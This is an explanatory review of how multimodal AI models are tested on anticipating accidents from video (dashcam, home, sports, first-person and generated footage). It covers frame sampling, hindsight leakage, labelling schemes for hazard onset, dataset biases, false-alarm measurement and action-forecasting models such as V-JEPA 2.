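# Anticipating accidents from video: whether multimodal models use how events unfold, not only a single frame

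## What it means to see an accident coming

Accident anticipation means predicting an accident from video that ends before the accident begins. Research started with cars and dashboard cameras and has since spread to homes, sports and workplaces. Much of the recent work concerns multimodal models, which are general-purpose models that take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. Papers also call them vision-language models (VLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). A warning system built on such a model would process a camera feed as it arrives and alert someone in time to act.

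*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a home camera records an infant starting to climb the rail of a crib and, about eight seconds later, falling over the edge. The hazard onset is the earliest moment at which annotators judge that visible evidence supports a warning, here the start of the climb. The point of no return is the later moment after which no intervention can prevent the fall. A useful warning must come early enough for the caregiver to cross the room before that point. The warning window runs from the hazard onset to the last moment at which a warning is still useful, and a warning's lead time is the time between it and the accident. If the caregiver needs three seconds and the point of no return comes half a second before the fall, the warning window is four and a half of the eight seconds.

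A model can do three separate tasks with footage of that nursery. It can recognise an accident that has already happened, when the infant is on the floor. It can spot a hazard visible in a still picture, such as a frayed lamp cord beside the crib. Or it can anticipate harm that is still developing, by noticing that the infant is climbing.

Recognizing a fall comes too late to prevent it, though it may bring help sooner. The danger from the cord does not change from hour to hour, so one photograph an hour would be enough to detect it. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such household hazards, including loose electrical cords, overloaded power strips, wet floors and blocked doorways. Anticipation is harder because the model must decide while the evidence is incomplete. The infant, for example, may sit back down. A model can therefore fail by giving no warning or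 by raising a false alarm, which is a warning given when no hazard is present or before one is visible.

Driving examiners make a similar distinction. The British government's page on the *Hazard perception test*, part of the theory exam for learner drivers, gives the example of a car parked at the roadside. The car becomes a "developing hazard" only when its indicator starts to flash and it begins to pull out. Learners earn up to five points for clicking soon after a hazard starts to develop, but none if they click continuously.

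### What a sequence adds to a snapshot

A snapshot is a single frame, usually the latest one available when the model must decide. Most obviously, it lacks speed and direction. Suppose two dashcam clips end on the same frame, motion blur aside, showing a car ten metres ahead with its brake lights off. In the first clip, the gap has been ten metres for the past five seconds. In the second, it was forty metres three seconds ago and has closed at ten metres per second since, so only the second driver needs a warning, with one second left before contact.

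The order of steps can matter just as much. An electrician with both hands in an open junction box is fairly safe if they switched off the power at the breaker panel first and in danger if they didn't, but the final frame may look the same. Earlier frames also show things that are now out of view, such as a toddler who walked behind a parked van two seconds ago. A sequence can also suggest what someone is trying to do. In the parked-car example, nidirect's *Preparing for the theory test*, the Northern Ireland government's version of the guidance, explains that the learner infers the driver's intention from the flashing indicator.

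For other hazards, a single frame is enough. If six heaters are plugged into one power strip, it is overloaded, and recognizing this doesn't require seeing what happened before or after.

Many real cases fall between these extremes, because a still often carries traces of motion, such as a lit brake light, a blurred wheel or a body leaning too far. *From Sports to Safety* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which builds a test from sports accidents, mentions a trampolinist whose tilted axis points to a landing off the mat. One good frame might show that. It also mentions a sprinter closing in on a staff member whose back is turned, a danger that builds up over many frames. A model that relies on the look of the latest frame could thus get a fair number of developing hazards right, but it would go wrong where safe and dangerous scenes look the same. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that models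 raise so many early alarms in traffic because a car merging normally looks almost the same as a car merging into a collision.

### How video reaches the model

A multimodal model receives video as a series of still frames, which software samples at some rate. An image encoder turns each frame into tokens, the numerical units that a language model also uses to represent pieces of words. The model then processes these visual tokens together with a text prompt.

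According to Google's documentation, the Gemini service extracts one frame per second from video by default and uses 66 tokens for each frame at low resolution, or 258 otherwise. Developers can choose a different rate, and Google cautions that fast action may lose detail at the default one. Newer Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves around the timeline and adjusts the frame rate itself. That helps with a long recording, but a live monitor has no finished timeline to move around in. For live input, the Live API takes separate still images at one frame per second. Research set-ups often use similar rates. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a study of how well models keep track of events in video, supplied about one frame per second to Gemini and two to Alibaba's Qwen.

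Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, sent the models five seconds of footage per request, as 31 images a sixth of a second apart, ordered from oldest to newest. A list of timestamps followed, with an instruction to decide whether to issue a warning now. The model returned a yes or no, a risk level and a short reason.

Such a request doesn't include speeds, so the model has to work them out by comparing where things are in one image with where they are in the next. Some encoders help a little. *Foresight* (Neupane, Bartaula and colleagues, 2026) used the video input of Qwen3-VL, which groups consecutive frames into pairs before encoding them, so some information about change can enter the tokens directly.

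The length of the window matters too. Vasileva's requests included nothing from earlier ones, so a toddler who disappeared behind a van six seconds ago would be missing from the model's input. Zhao and colleagues used three-second windows but passed a short written summary from each window to the next, so information about the toddler would carry over only if the model included it in the summary.

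Sampling one frame per second can miss brief hazards. If a hazard is visible for less than a second and starts at a random moment between two samples, the chance that it appears in no frame is one minus its duration in seconds, so a 0.6-second hazard is missed 40% of the time. In another of Zhao and colleagues' cases, a vehicle ahead brakes and a collision with a cyclist follows 1.5 seconds later. If the driver needs one second to react, that leaves half a second to give a warning, and at one frame per second there is a 50% chance that no frame falls within it.

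This crash is not unusually fast. In *RiskCueBench*, Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) marked the early signs of danger in 252 car-crash clips and found that they lasted 1.38 seconds on average. The paper also gives 2.4 seconds for high-risk clips, but that figure matches the average over crash and normal-driving clips combined. The table shows how many frames fall inside hazards of different lengths.

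| How long the evidence lasts | 1 frame per second | 2 frames per second | 6 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (braking case, with one second kept for the driver) | 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.38 s (average crash signal in Luo and colleagues) | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 8 or 9 |
| 8 s (infant on the crib rail) | 8 | 16 | 48 |

A single frame inside the hazard is better than none, since the model can compare it with the frame before. But at one frame per second, the comparison shows only the average change over a whole second, part of which may precede the danger. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time. An indicator that flashes exactly once per second will also look permanently lit or permanently dark at this frame rate.

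Denser sampling uses more tokens. At 258 tokens per frame, five seconds of video takes about 1,300 tokens at one frame per second and about 8,000 at Vasileva's sampling density. A monitor that makes a fresh decision every half second at that density would process about 16,000 tokens for each second of footage.

Extra frames help some models more than others. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, wrote 1,000 questions about brief events in videos of many kinds. In a sample of 300 videos, 87.7% of the events that decided the answer lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame per second, 38.3% at five, and about 36% at eight and sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 24.1% at one frame per second to 25.7% at sixteen. The researchers chose events that sparse sampling tends to miss, so these figures probably overstate the benefit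 for slower hazards such as the crib. Vasileva compared 11 frames with 31 over the same five seconds, and three leading models made the same decision at both settings in 86% to 95% of cases. That check covered only 84 windows, and its sparser setting was still two frames per second, twice Google's default.

Missing frames are only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues had people check whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer each question. At eight frames per second, they did in 278 to 291 of the 300 cases, depending on the model, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. A warning system needs a frame rate fast enough for the hazards it must detect, but a faster rate may not make the model use the evidence it receives.

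One compromise is to vary the frame rate. The system that Neupane and colleagues built can run at one frame per second while little is happening and rise to eight when the model predicts something relevant, such as a shot at goal in a football match. This is somewhat circular for accidents, because the model has to detect the first sign of trouble at the slow rate before it can switch to the fast one. The approach therefore suits hazards that develop slowly, such as an infant climbing, better than sudden ones, such as a car braking.

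### The hindsight problem

A model that receives footage of the crash is describing the accident rather than forecasting it. Luo and colleagues point out that many video-risk datasets show the model the full sequence, including the accident. A high score on such data may show only that the model can recognise a crash.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much the later footage helps. In each sports clip, they marked the earliest perceptible cue and the most obvious moment, when the accident is plain and irreversible, such as the fall itself. They cut the clips at different points and asked models what mattered most in the scene, without mentioning danger. Qwen3-VL-8B pointed to a hazard in 9% of clips that stopped at the earliest cue, 24% of those that stopped halfway, and 35% of those that ran to the most obvious moment. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 did so in 59% of clips at the earliest cue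 and 86% at the halfway point. Only the score at the earliest cue is good evidence of anticipation. Vasileva included a similar check, with windows that ended 1.5 seconds after the accident. Five of the six models warned in 69% to 81% of these windows, too late to prevent the accident.

Streaming evaluation keeps a model from using later frames by showing it only past and current ones, and the model must decide repeatedly whether to warn. Vasileva's prompt also told models not to rely on hindsight, file names or knowledge of the dataset, but such an instruction is a weaker safeguard than withholding the later frames.

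The task is still feasible when the clip is cut early. On Luo and colleagues' car clips, which contain only the early signal, people scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best models scored about 0.7, and random guessing 0.5. However, the human score may make the task look easier than it is. The normal-driving clips averaged 3.49 seconds and the crash clips 1.38, so length alone was a clue to the answer.

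Hindsight also affects the people who label the footage. An annotator who knows that a scooter will end up under the car can look back for the first sign of it, while a live observer has to pick that scooter out of everything else on the road. Vasileva had three people judge the same frames the models received, without showing them how the clip ended. In 29% of 120 dashcam clips, a majority of the three first called for a warning before the annotated hazard onset. Some of that was caution, since a majority also warned early in 10% of clips that contained no hazard. But an onset marked in retrospect is an estimate, and a system can miss it by half a second without being wrong. Some accidents give no usable sign, and Zhao and colleagues excluded clips whose danger was "only inferable in retrospect".

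### From dashcams to general-purpose models

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026), a paper on traffic accidents, credits Fu-Hsiang Chan and colleagues with the first work, in 2016, on anticipating collisions from dashcam video. For years afterwards, researchers mostly trained dedicated models on driving footage. In 2020, Dave Epstein, Boyuan Chen and Carl Vondrick widened the subject with *Oops!*, a collection of videos of people's actions going wrong.

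Research on anticipating accidents began to include general-purpose multimodal models around 2025, when Youliang Yuan and colleagues tested whether such models would warn of risks without being prompted when shown a series of still images. The models missed roughly half of the risks. Tests on video followed in 2026.

These newer models have broad knowledge of the world, so they can connect a crib, an infant and a rail without any training on falls from cribs. The same knowledge makes their successes hard to interpret, because a model can warn at the right moment by recognizing a scene that tends to precede accidents, without following the events. This shortcut gives the same answer as real anticipation on many clips, but not when ordinary traffic looks alarming or when a dangerous approach ends on an ordinary-looking frame. Anyone who builds or judges a warning system therefore needs to know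 whether the model uses how events unfold or only the latest frame, and whether its warnings come early enough, and with few enough false alarms, for a person or a robot to act on them.

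## Choosing footage and marking when danger begins

How well a test can answer either question depends on its footage and on when its makers mark the start of danger. Vasileva checked 37 video datasets of accidents, violence and other harm for five properties: real footage; exact times for the hazard onset and the accident; enough video before the onset; comparable hazard-free clips; and boxes locating the hazard, under a licence that allows edited copies. None had all five. The table compares seven sets of real footage. Most of the dashcam dataset sizes come from *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025).

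| Dataset | Footage | What the time labels mark | Hazard-free clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 1,750 dashcam clips of 5 seconds | Accident, always in the last half-second | 1,130 |
| CCD | 4,500 dashcam clips of 5 seconds | Collision, always in the last 2 seconds | Yes, but only partly comparable |
| DADA-2000 | 1,962 dashcam clips | First appearance of the other vehicle; collision | None |
| MM-AU | Dashcam clips from DADA-2000 and other sets | Onset and accident, plus boxes around road users | None |
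| Nexar | 1,500 dashcam clips of about 40 seconds | Earliest moment a driver should act; collision or near miss | 750 |
| Oops! | Videos of people's actions going wrong | Moment the action starts to fail | None |
| SmartHome-Bench | Home security cameras | None; one label covers the whole clip | Yes |

### Dashcams

In *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2016) assembled the DAD dataset from 620 videos, most from crowded roads in six Taiwanese cities. They cut 620 clips with an accident and 1,130 without one from these videos.

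DAD's weakness for building driver warning systems is that most of its crashes don't involve the recording car. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) reviewed the accidents in its test portion and found that only 13 of the 163 usable ones did. Accidents that didn't involve the recording car made up 92% of the total in DAD, 44% in another dashcam set called DoTA, and 40% in DADA-2000. A model that learns to flag all of them will sound an alarm for a crash two lanes over. The reviewers work for Nexar, a dashcam company whose own dataset contains no such accidents, but they published their labels, so others can check them. Crashes between other cars are still suitable for testing whether a model follows events.

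Nexar's cameras save a clip when they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these clips, and Moura and colleagues then sampled 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 stretches of normal driving. They kept only events in which the front of the recording car hit or nearly hit another car or truck. A system tuned only on Nexar therefore gets no labelled examples of collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

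Dashcam datasets also differ in how they define the start of danger. Suppose a parked van comes into view at 0 seconds, signals at 3, pulls out at 4, makes a collision inevitable at 5 and hits the car at 6. DADA-2000's danger interval starts when the van appears, at 0 seconds. DoTA's annotators marked the moment an accident seemed inevitable, which here is 5 seconds. Nexar uses the earliest moment at which a driver should intervene, which here is 3 or 4 seconds. An alarm at 2 seconds would be on time under DADA-2000's rule but too early under the other two. Moura and colleagues call DADA-2000's rule more objective but biased towards early times, since a vehicle's mere presence doesn't make a crash predictable. Lead times from different datasets are therefore comparable only if someone has relabelled the clips by one rule.

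MM-AU includes some of this relabelling. Its onset times are averages over five annotators, and ten annotators hand-corrected the boxes around road users in every fifth frame. But it contains only accidents, so it cannot be used to measure how often a model raises an alarm on an ordinary drive. It also overlaps with newer tests. Vasileva found that MM-AU contains 102 of the 105 DADA-2000 clips in PaSBench-Video, the benchmark with the crib example. A developer who trains on MM-AU and tests on PaSBench-Video should remove the duplicates first.

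### Homes and everyday mishaps

Oops! covers a much wider range of activities than any dashcam dataset. Its labels mark the moment an action starts to fail, such as when a skateboarder's foot slips off the board. That moment may come well after a hazard became visible, and the failure may be harmless. Three workers labelled each clip, and their answers typically spread over about half a second, which is good agreement for this kind of judgment. Because every clip contains a failure, a model could correctly predict whether one occurs in every clip by always answering yes.

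Hazards in SmartHome-Bench develop more slowly. Zhao and colleagues took 113 risk clips from it for PaSBench-Video and added the missing times themselves. The median interval from hazard onset to accident was 11.9 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for both the 71 clips they took from Oops! and those from DADA-2000. They group SmartHome-Bench and Oops! under "daily life", together with a few surveillance clips, so an average score for that group mixes these slower hazards with ones that typically leave only about two seconds to react.

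### First-person video and its shortage of accidents

A wearable assistant or household robot would work from egocentric video, which is recorded from the viewpoint of the person or robot acting. The camera moves with the body, and hands often hide the object that matters, so dashcam or security footage is a poor substitute.

Plenty of egocentric video exists. Ego4D contains 3,670 hours of daily life recorded by 931 wearers in 74 locations (*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, a 2026 survey). EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is smaller but has denser labels. It contains about 100 hours from 45 kitchens, divided into 90,000 action segments labeled with 97 kinds of verb and 300 kinds of noun, as in "cut onion" (Wang and Xu, 2026, *TAP-JEPA*). Ego-Exo4D contains 1,286 hours of skilled activities recorded from first-person and third-person viewpoints at once (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Building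 Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant*).

These sets lack accidents. *EgoSafe* (2026) notes that large egocentric datasets concentrate on daily routines. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023, or about one for every five or six residents. Ego4D amounts to seven and a half months of one person's life, at 16 waking hours a day, so at the average rate it would contain roughly a tenth of an injury. Near misses and small mishaps are surely more common, but a test of warnings needs hundreds of labelled cases. Driving research has the same problem. *NSF-HRPT* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that large general collections such as Waymo Open and nuScenes contain few critical incidents.

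Several newer egocentric sets come closer to safety without quite reaching accidents:

- *PEDESTRIAN* (2025) covers obstacles on pavements, and *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) covers objects that may affect the wearer's passage. Both suit a walking aid, but an obstacle is a hazard that a still picture can often show.
- EgoPolice consists of police body-camera footage. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, describes its consequential events as rare and its visibility as poor, which is realistic but leaves few positive cases.
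- *EgoMAGIC* (2026) shows field medicine, so the injury comes before the footage starts.
- EgoSafe-Bench, the dataset that *EgoSafe* introduces, deals with safety-critical scenes directly. Its labels are questions and answers about causes, not times at which to warn.

Recordings of people making mistakes in a procedure are perhaps the best real substitute. HoloAssist, for example, has 166 hours of people carrying out 20 kinds of task. Li and colleagues explain that a step in these tasks can look correct on its own but be wrong because it comes at the wrong time. The electrician who opens a junction box before switching off the power makes this kind of mistake. However, the labels mark errors, not danger, and most errors in assembling furniture or cooking hurt nobody.

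### Accidents made to order

Benchmark makers have produced the footage they lacked with video generators, models that create clips from written prompts. Jindal and colleagues argue that waiting for reports of real accidents caused by robots would yield little data and involve serious harm to people. For the video part of their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, they started from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals supply to a national monitoring system. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the reports into scenarios, and Google's video generator Veo 3 to turn the scenarios into clips of five to ten seconds in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. The final set has 287 clips.

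For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew on the same hospital data to make 438 clips of household robots doing something dangerous. They generated some with Veo 3.1 and recorded others in BEHAVIOR, a physics simulator in which people steered robots into hazards by hand. Zhao and colleagues generated 79 of PaSBench-Video's 481 risk clips with another model, Kling v3 Omni, because they found no real dataset with enough suitable footage of care settings (33 clips) or industrial ones (46 clips).

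The obvious risk is that clips get the physics wrong. Pu and colleagues had people discard clips that broke basic physical laws, and Jindal and colleagues removed clips that looked unreal or moved impossibly. Such checks catch a cup that passes through a table, but they are less likely to catch a one-metre fall that takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.45, an error that changes how long a viewer has to react. The simulator avoids this error because it computes motion from physical rules, but its footage looks less realistic.

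A staged lead-up is harder to filter out because the prompts specify it. Zhao and colleagues' final script for the care scenes has three four-second shots: the setting, a sustained warning, and the accident with its aftermath. A monitor that warned five seconds into every clip, whatever the video showed, would always fall within the scripted warning period. This shortcut is weakened, but not removed, because generators don't follow scripts exactly and annotators re-timed the finished clips. In at least one care clip, the labelled danger lasts all twelve seconds, so no warning can be too early.

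The scripts also called for a fixed camera, a full view of the body and no cuts, and the industrial prompts asked for clearly visible risk factors. In real footage, a door or somebody's back often blocks the view, so hazards are probably easier to notice in the generated clips than in a real ward or factory. Vasileva left all 79 generated clips out of her own tests. A less drastic option is to report results on generated and real clips separately, which PaSBench-Video's division by domain makes possible.

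### One accident under three labelling schemes

The table shows how three labelling schemes differ when applied to the crib accident. Suppose the infant starts to climb 4 seconds into the clip, reaches the point of no return at 11.5 seconds, and starts to fall at 12 seconds. HomeSafe-Bench covers only accidents that robots cause, but its scheme is easy to apply here.

| Time | Event | PaSBench-Video | HomeSafe-Bench | ASIMOV-2.0 |
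|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | The infant starts to climb | Hazard onset | Intent onset | |
| 11.0 s | A robot beside the crib has its last chance to reach out | | | Last useful intervention |
| 11.3 s | The infant is leaning over the rail | | Intervention deadline | |
| 11.5 s | The infant's weight tips past the rail | | Point of no return | |
| 12.0 s | The fall starts | Accident | | |
| 12.5 s | The infant hits the floor | | Impact | |

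Zhao and colleagues mark two frames, the hazard onset and the first frame of the harmful event itself. This simple method works for traffic, homes and factories, but it doesn't mark when the event can no longer be prevented. If the event starts at 12.0 seconds, a warning at 11.8 falls between the two marks even though it comes too late for anyone to use. The team therefore requires a minimum lead time, normally one second, which makes 11.0 seconds the latest acceptable time for a warning.

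Pu and colleagues mark the point of no return directly, but define it more loosely than this report does, as the moment beyond which harm becomes highly probable. They also mark intent onset, the moment an action first visibly heads toward danger. The intervention deadline is 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, and a warning between intent onset and the deadline earns full marks. That margin might suit an automatic stop built into a robot, but it is far too short for the caregiver, who needed three seconds to cross the room and therefore needs a warning by 8.5 seconds. A warning at 10.0 seconds would pass under both schemes but come too late for the caregiver.

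Jindal and colleagues instead asked five raters per clip to mark the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have intervened to prevent the injury. The answer includes some allowance for how long the robot takes to act, but each rater has to imagine how fast and how close the robot is. This label tests whether a model can identify when rescue stops being possible, but it has no starting point, so it cannot separate a timely warning from a premature one. If a model names 6.0 seconds for the crib clip, its answer is five seconds off, even though a warning at that point would have been excellent.

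For a real system, it is best to label the onset, the point of no return and the accident, then subtract the response time of whoever will act to find when a warning must come. The same labels can be used whether the responder is a robot, a nearby parent or a nurse down the corridor.

People find some of these moments hard to place. Two annotators independently labelled each HomeSafe-Bench clip, and on average they differed by 1.1 seconds on intent onset, 0.8 on the point of no return and 1.9 on impact. Their agreement scored 0.45 for onset and 0.40 for impact, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pu and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, but those two scores seem too low to support that. The average difference of 0.8 seconds on the point of no return is also four times the 200-millisecond margin that depends on it. The low score for impact is surprising, since contact with a floor should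 be easy to see. One likely cause is that some clips end before any accident happens, and in those the impact label defaults to the final frame.

Pu and colleagues relabelled the 238 clips that had conflicting answers. Jindal and colleagues instead dropped clips if the raters' times had a standard deviation of one second or more. Dropping clips gives cleaner labels but removes the hazards that people find ambiguous, which may be the ones where a monitor's judgment matters most.

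### When the label errs late

When the onset was unclear, Zhao and colleagues told annotators to choose a later frame, because they thought marking it too early would penalize reasonable warnings. But their scoring rule accepts a first warning only if it comes after the onset, so a later onset shortens the acceptable period and can penalize more of these warnings. If the infant grips the rail at 3.0 seconds and lifts a leg at 4.0, and the annotator chooses 4.0, a warning at 3.5 counts as too early. People watching without hindsight also often warn before the labelled onset, as Vasileva's raters did. Some warnings that PaSBench-Video classes as premature may therefore be sensible.

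Nexar's labels also err on the late side, but in this dataset that helps. Ten annotators marked when each collision became predictable, and Moura and colleagues took the second-latest answer. (Vasileva's survey gives the rule as the median, but the team used the median only for the time of the collision.) Their test clips stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event. They made the 1.0 and 1.5 second cuts only where the labelled danger had already begun, so a late label excludes clips that end before most people could see anything wrong. However, they made the half-second cut for every event, and in some of their videos the danger is visible for only a few frames, so no model could fairly be expected to anticipate those events.

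The rule for marking when danger begins can change how difficult the same footage appears. By Nexar's own labels, danger is visible for 1.6 seconds on average and never for more than 4.5 seconds. In the 96 Nexar clips used in PaSBench-Video, it is labeled as visible for 4.1 seconds on average. Part of the increase comes from Zhao and colleagues removing or rechecking the shortest cases. But the new average is so close to Nexar's maximum that they probably also marked many onsets earlier than Nexar's annotators did.

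### Which accidents get in

Zhao and colleagues excluded accidents that nobody could have predicted from the footage, accidents that nobody could have prevented, deliberate stunts, and hazards that only sound or other sensors would reveal. These exclusions make sense because unforeseeable accidents would lower every model's score equally. However, they also mean that a score doesn't measure how many accidents a monitor would prevent. If half the accidents in a home give no visible warning and a model catches 60% of the rest, it catches 30% overall.

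To apply the criteria, the team gave two multimodal models, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three frames from around the time of each event, and kept a clip only if both models judged that it met all four criteria. This removed about 70% of the candidates. A hazard that is clear from three stills is more likely to pass than one that shows only in continuous movement, such as a car closing steadily on another. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the cases that would separate a model that follows events from one that relies on a single frame. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models tested, and it may have an advantage on clips it helped choose.

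People then reviewed the 1,634 clips that had passed the models and kept 481. They kept about 17% of the clips from Oops!, 34% from SmartHome-Bench and 44% of the generated clips. The higher rate for generated clips is expected, because they were written to contain the visible, avoidable hazards the reviewers were looking for, while real mishaps are messier.

Technical requirements also limit which clips can be used. Vasileva's models needed five seconds of video before each decision, so she kept only clips with at least 5.5 seconds before the onset. Of the 402 real risk clips in PaSBench-Video, 176 qualified. Such a rule excludes accidents that begin soon after a camera starts recording, and home cameras that switch on when they detect movement may record many of these.

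A fixed accident position creates another shortcut. The accident always falls in the last ten of 100 frames in DAD, and in the last two of five seconds in CCD. A model trained on DAD can learn that risk rises with the frame number. This helps it time its alarms, but not identify which clips contain accidents, because the safe clips are equally long. On DAD, a model that recognizes risky-looking streets and always raises its alarm at the three-second mark would score a lead time of 1.5 to 2 seconds on every accident it flagged, without following any vehicle. Cutting each clip at a random distance from the accident would remove the pattern.

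### Safe clips from the same setting

A test needs hazard-free clips to measure false alarms, and these must resemble the risky clips in everything except the hazard. If every accident came from a night-time security camera and every safe clip from a sunny kitchen, a model could get a perfect score from the lighting alone. Mixing generated accidents with real safe footage would cause the same problem, since a model could learn to tell the clips apart by the generator's visual style.

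The better datasets take accident and normal clips from the same source. DAD takes both from the same 620 videos. Nexar's normal clips also come from cameras that sensed a jolt, so hard braking alone doesn't distinguish them from accident clips. For accident-only datasets, Goldshmidt and colleagues made safe clips from the first four seconds of videos in which people saw no danger until at least 4.5 seconds in. This matches the road, weather and camera exactly, but it produced only 40 safe clips for DoTA, compared with 327 accidents, and all 40 come from the start of a video.

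The timing of normal and dangerous clips also has to match. Moura and colleagues gave each normal drive in their test set a fictitious collision time near the middle of the video, where most real events fall, and cut the clip relative to that time. Vasileva paired each hazard-free clip with a risky one from the same source and questioned the models at the same number of seconds into both. A model then cannot improve its score simply by predicting danger more often later in a clip.

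Clip length also affects how many clips contain a false alarm. A monitor that raises false alarms at random, averaging one a minute, would raise at least one in about 26% of 18-second clips and 63% of 60-second clips. In PaSBench-Video, the median hazard-free clip is roughly 18 seconds long if it comes from SmartHome-Bench and 60 seconds if it comes from the other surveillance source. Counting false alarms per hour would allow a fairer comparison between the two sources.

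PaSBench-Video's 259 hazard-free clips come from Nexar, SmartHome-Bench and that surveillance collection. None show care settings or industry, so a model's results in those settings show how often it warns of danger but not how often it would give a warning during a safe shift. HomeSafe-Bench has no hazard-free clips, so the only false alarms it can count are warnings given before the intent onset.

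Matched normal clips can also be too clearly safe. Zhao and colleagues removed any normal clip with even a marginal sign of danger, which cut the pool from 315 to 259. This avoids penalizing models for reasonable warnings, but marginal signs are common in real homes and on real roads, such as a toddler near the stairs who turns back or a car that drifts towards the line and corrects. A monitor will therefore probably raise more false alarms in use than on these clips. Before installing one, a developer should collect several days of accident-free video from the actual camera, including near misses, and count the alarms.

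## Forecasting a person's next action from first-person video

Many household accidents begin with something a person does, such as pouring water into hot oil. A model that could forecast the next action from a wearable camera might be able to warn the person before they did it. The standard test uses EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of first-person cooking videos. The videos aren't labeled for danger, but work on them shows how far ahead models can forecast ordinary actions.

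Each test clip ends one second before an action starts, and the model must name the coming verb, the noun and the pair, such as "cut", "onion" and "cut onion". Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JFAA*, write the permitted footage as the interval

[t − (A + O), t − A]

where t is the start of the action, A is the anticipation time, which the rules fix at one second, and O is the length of footage, which entrants choose. If the wearer starts cutting 60 seconds into a recording and O is four seconds, the model receives the footage from 55 to 59 seconds.

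### Recall at 5

Several next actions are often reasonable, so the model makes five guesses and gets credit if the right answer is among them. The official score, mean-class recall at 5, is the share of clips with a correct guess, worked out separately for each class of action and then averaged over the classes. Suppose a test has 100 clips and three classes:

| Next action | Clips | Right answer among the five guesses | Recall at 5 |
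|---|---|---|---|
| take plate | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| cut onion | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| pour oil | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The model is right on 85 of the 100 clips, but its mean-class recall is (90 + 50 + 0) / 3, or 46.7%. Averaging over classes keeps a model from scoring well on common actions alone. This suits safety work, since dangerous actions tend to be rare. However, a correct fifth guess counts as much as a correct first guess, with no penalty for the four wrong ones. A warning system that acted on all five guesses would raise many false alarms.

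### How V-JEPA 2 makes a forecast

Meta's V-JEPA 2 made a large advance on this test. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built the model in three steps.

First, they trained two networks on more than a million hours of internet video, without action labels. Software hides parts of each clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the content, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden parts. Training minimises

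| P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the full clip, m marks where the hidden parts are, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which supplies the target features. Because the model predicts features rather than pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

Second, the researchers froze both networks and gave the encoder four seconds of kitchen video at eight frames per second. The predictor then estimated the features of a frame one second after the clip, as it would for any other hidden part.

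Third, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the verb, the noun and the verb-noun pair from the encoder's and predictor's features. They trained only the probe on the kitchen labels.

V-JEPA 2's recall at 5 for the verb-noun pair rose with encoder size, from 32.7% at 300 million parameters to 36.5% at 600 million and 38.0% at one billion. Sharper frames raised the largest model's score to 39.7%, which means that for an average class of action, its five guesses include the right pair about 40% of the time. The previous best, PlausiVL, with eight billion parameters, had reached 27.6%. With the sharper frames, V-JEPA 2 scored 63.6% on verbs and 57.1% on nouns.

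Most of this success comes from the encoder's features rather than from the predictor, the step that forecasts what comes next. When Assran and colleagues gave the probe only the encoder's features, it was already competitive, and adding the predictor's features brought a small gain. The predictor's features alone did much worse. They conclude that the test mostly requires "strong semantic understanding, as opposed to forecasting capabilities". For example, recognising that someone is standing at a sink with a dirty plate narrows down what they will do next.

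V-JEPA 2's encoder captures movement. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising how hands move objects, it scored 75.3%, while the best of three image encoders scored 55.4%. Longer clips and higher frame rates also improved the kitchen forecasts, up to a point. V-JEPA 2 therefore probably uses some motion, but these results don't show how much of the 39.7% it could have reached from the last frame alone.

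### Forecasting further ahead

One second is little time to warn anyone, and the model's processing uses up some of it. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) tests gaps of up to ten seconds with a model that adds language to V-JEPA 2. The new model's predictor, built from layers of a Llama language model, takes the video features and a written question and outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the answer. Two answers with similar meanings, such as "the lamp is turned off" and "the room will go dark", should have similar embeddings even though they share few words. The table gives recall at 5 for both models.

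| Model | Encoder parameters | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, sharper frames | 1 billion | 39.7% | 28.6% | 19.3% | 8.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 300 million | 32.7% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| VL-JEPA | 300 million | 34.2% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 11.7% |

With the same encoder, VL-JEPA leads by 1.5 points at one second and 4.6 points at ten. The lead may grow because a hand's position is little help in predicting what a person will do ten seconds later, while knowledge of how cooking usually proceeds still helps. But Chen and colleagues fine-tuned VL-JEPA for the task and gave it a larger trainable part, so language may not account for the whole lead.

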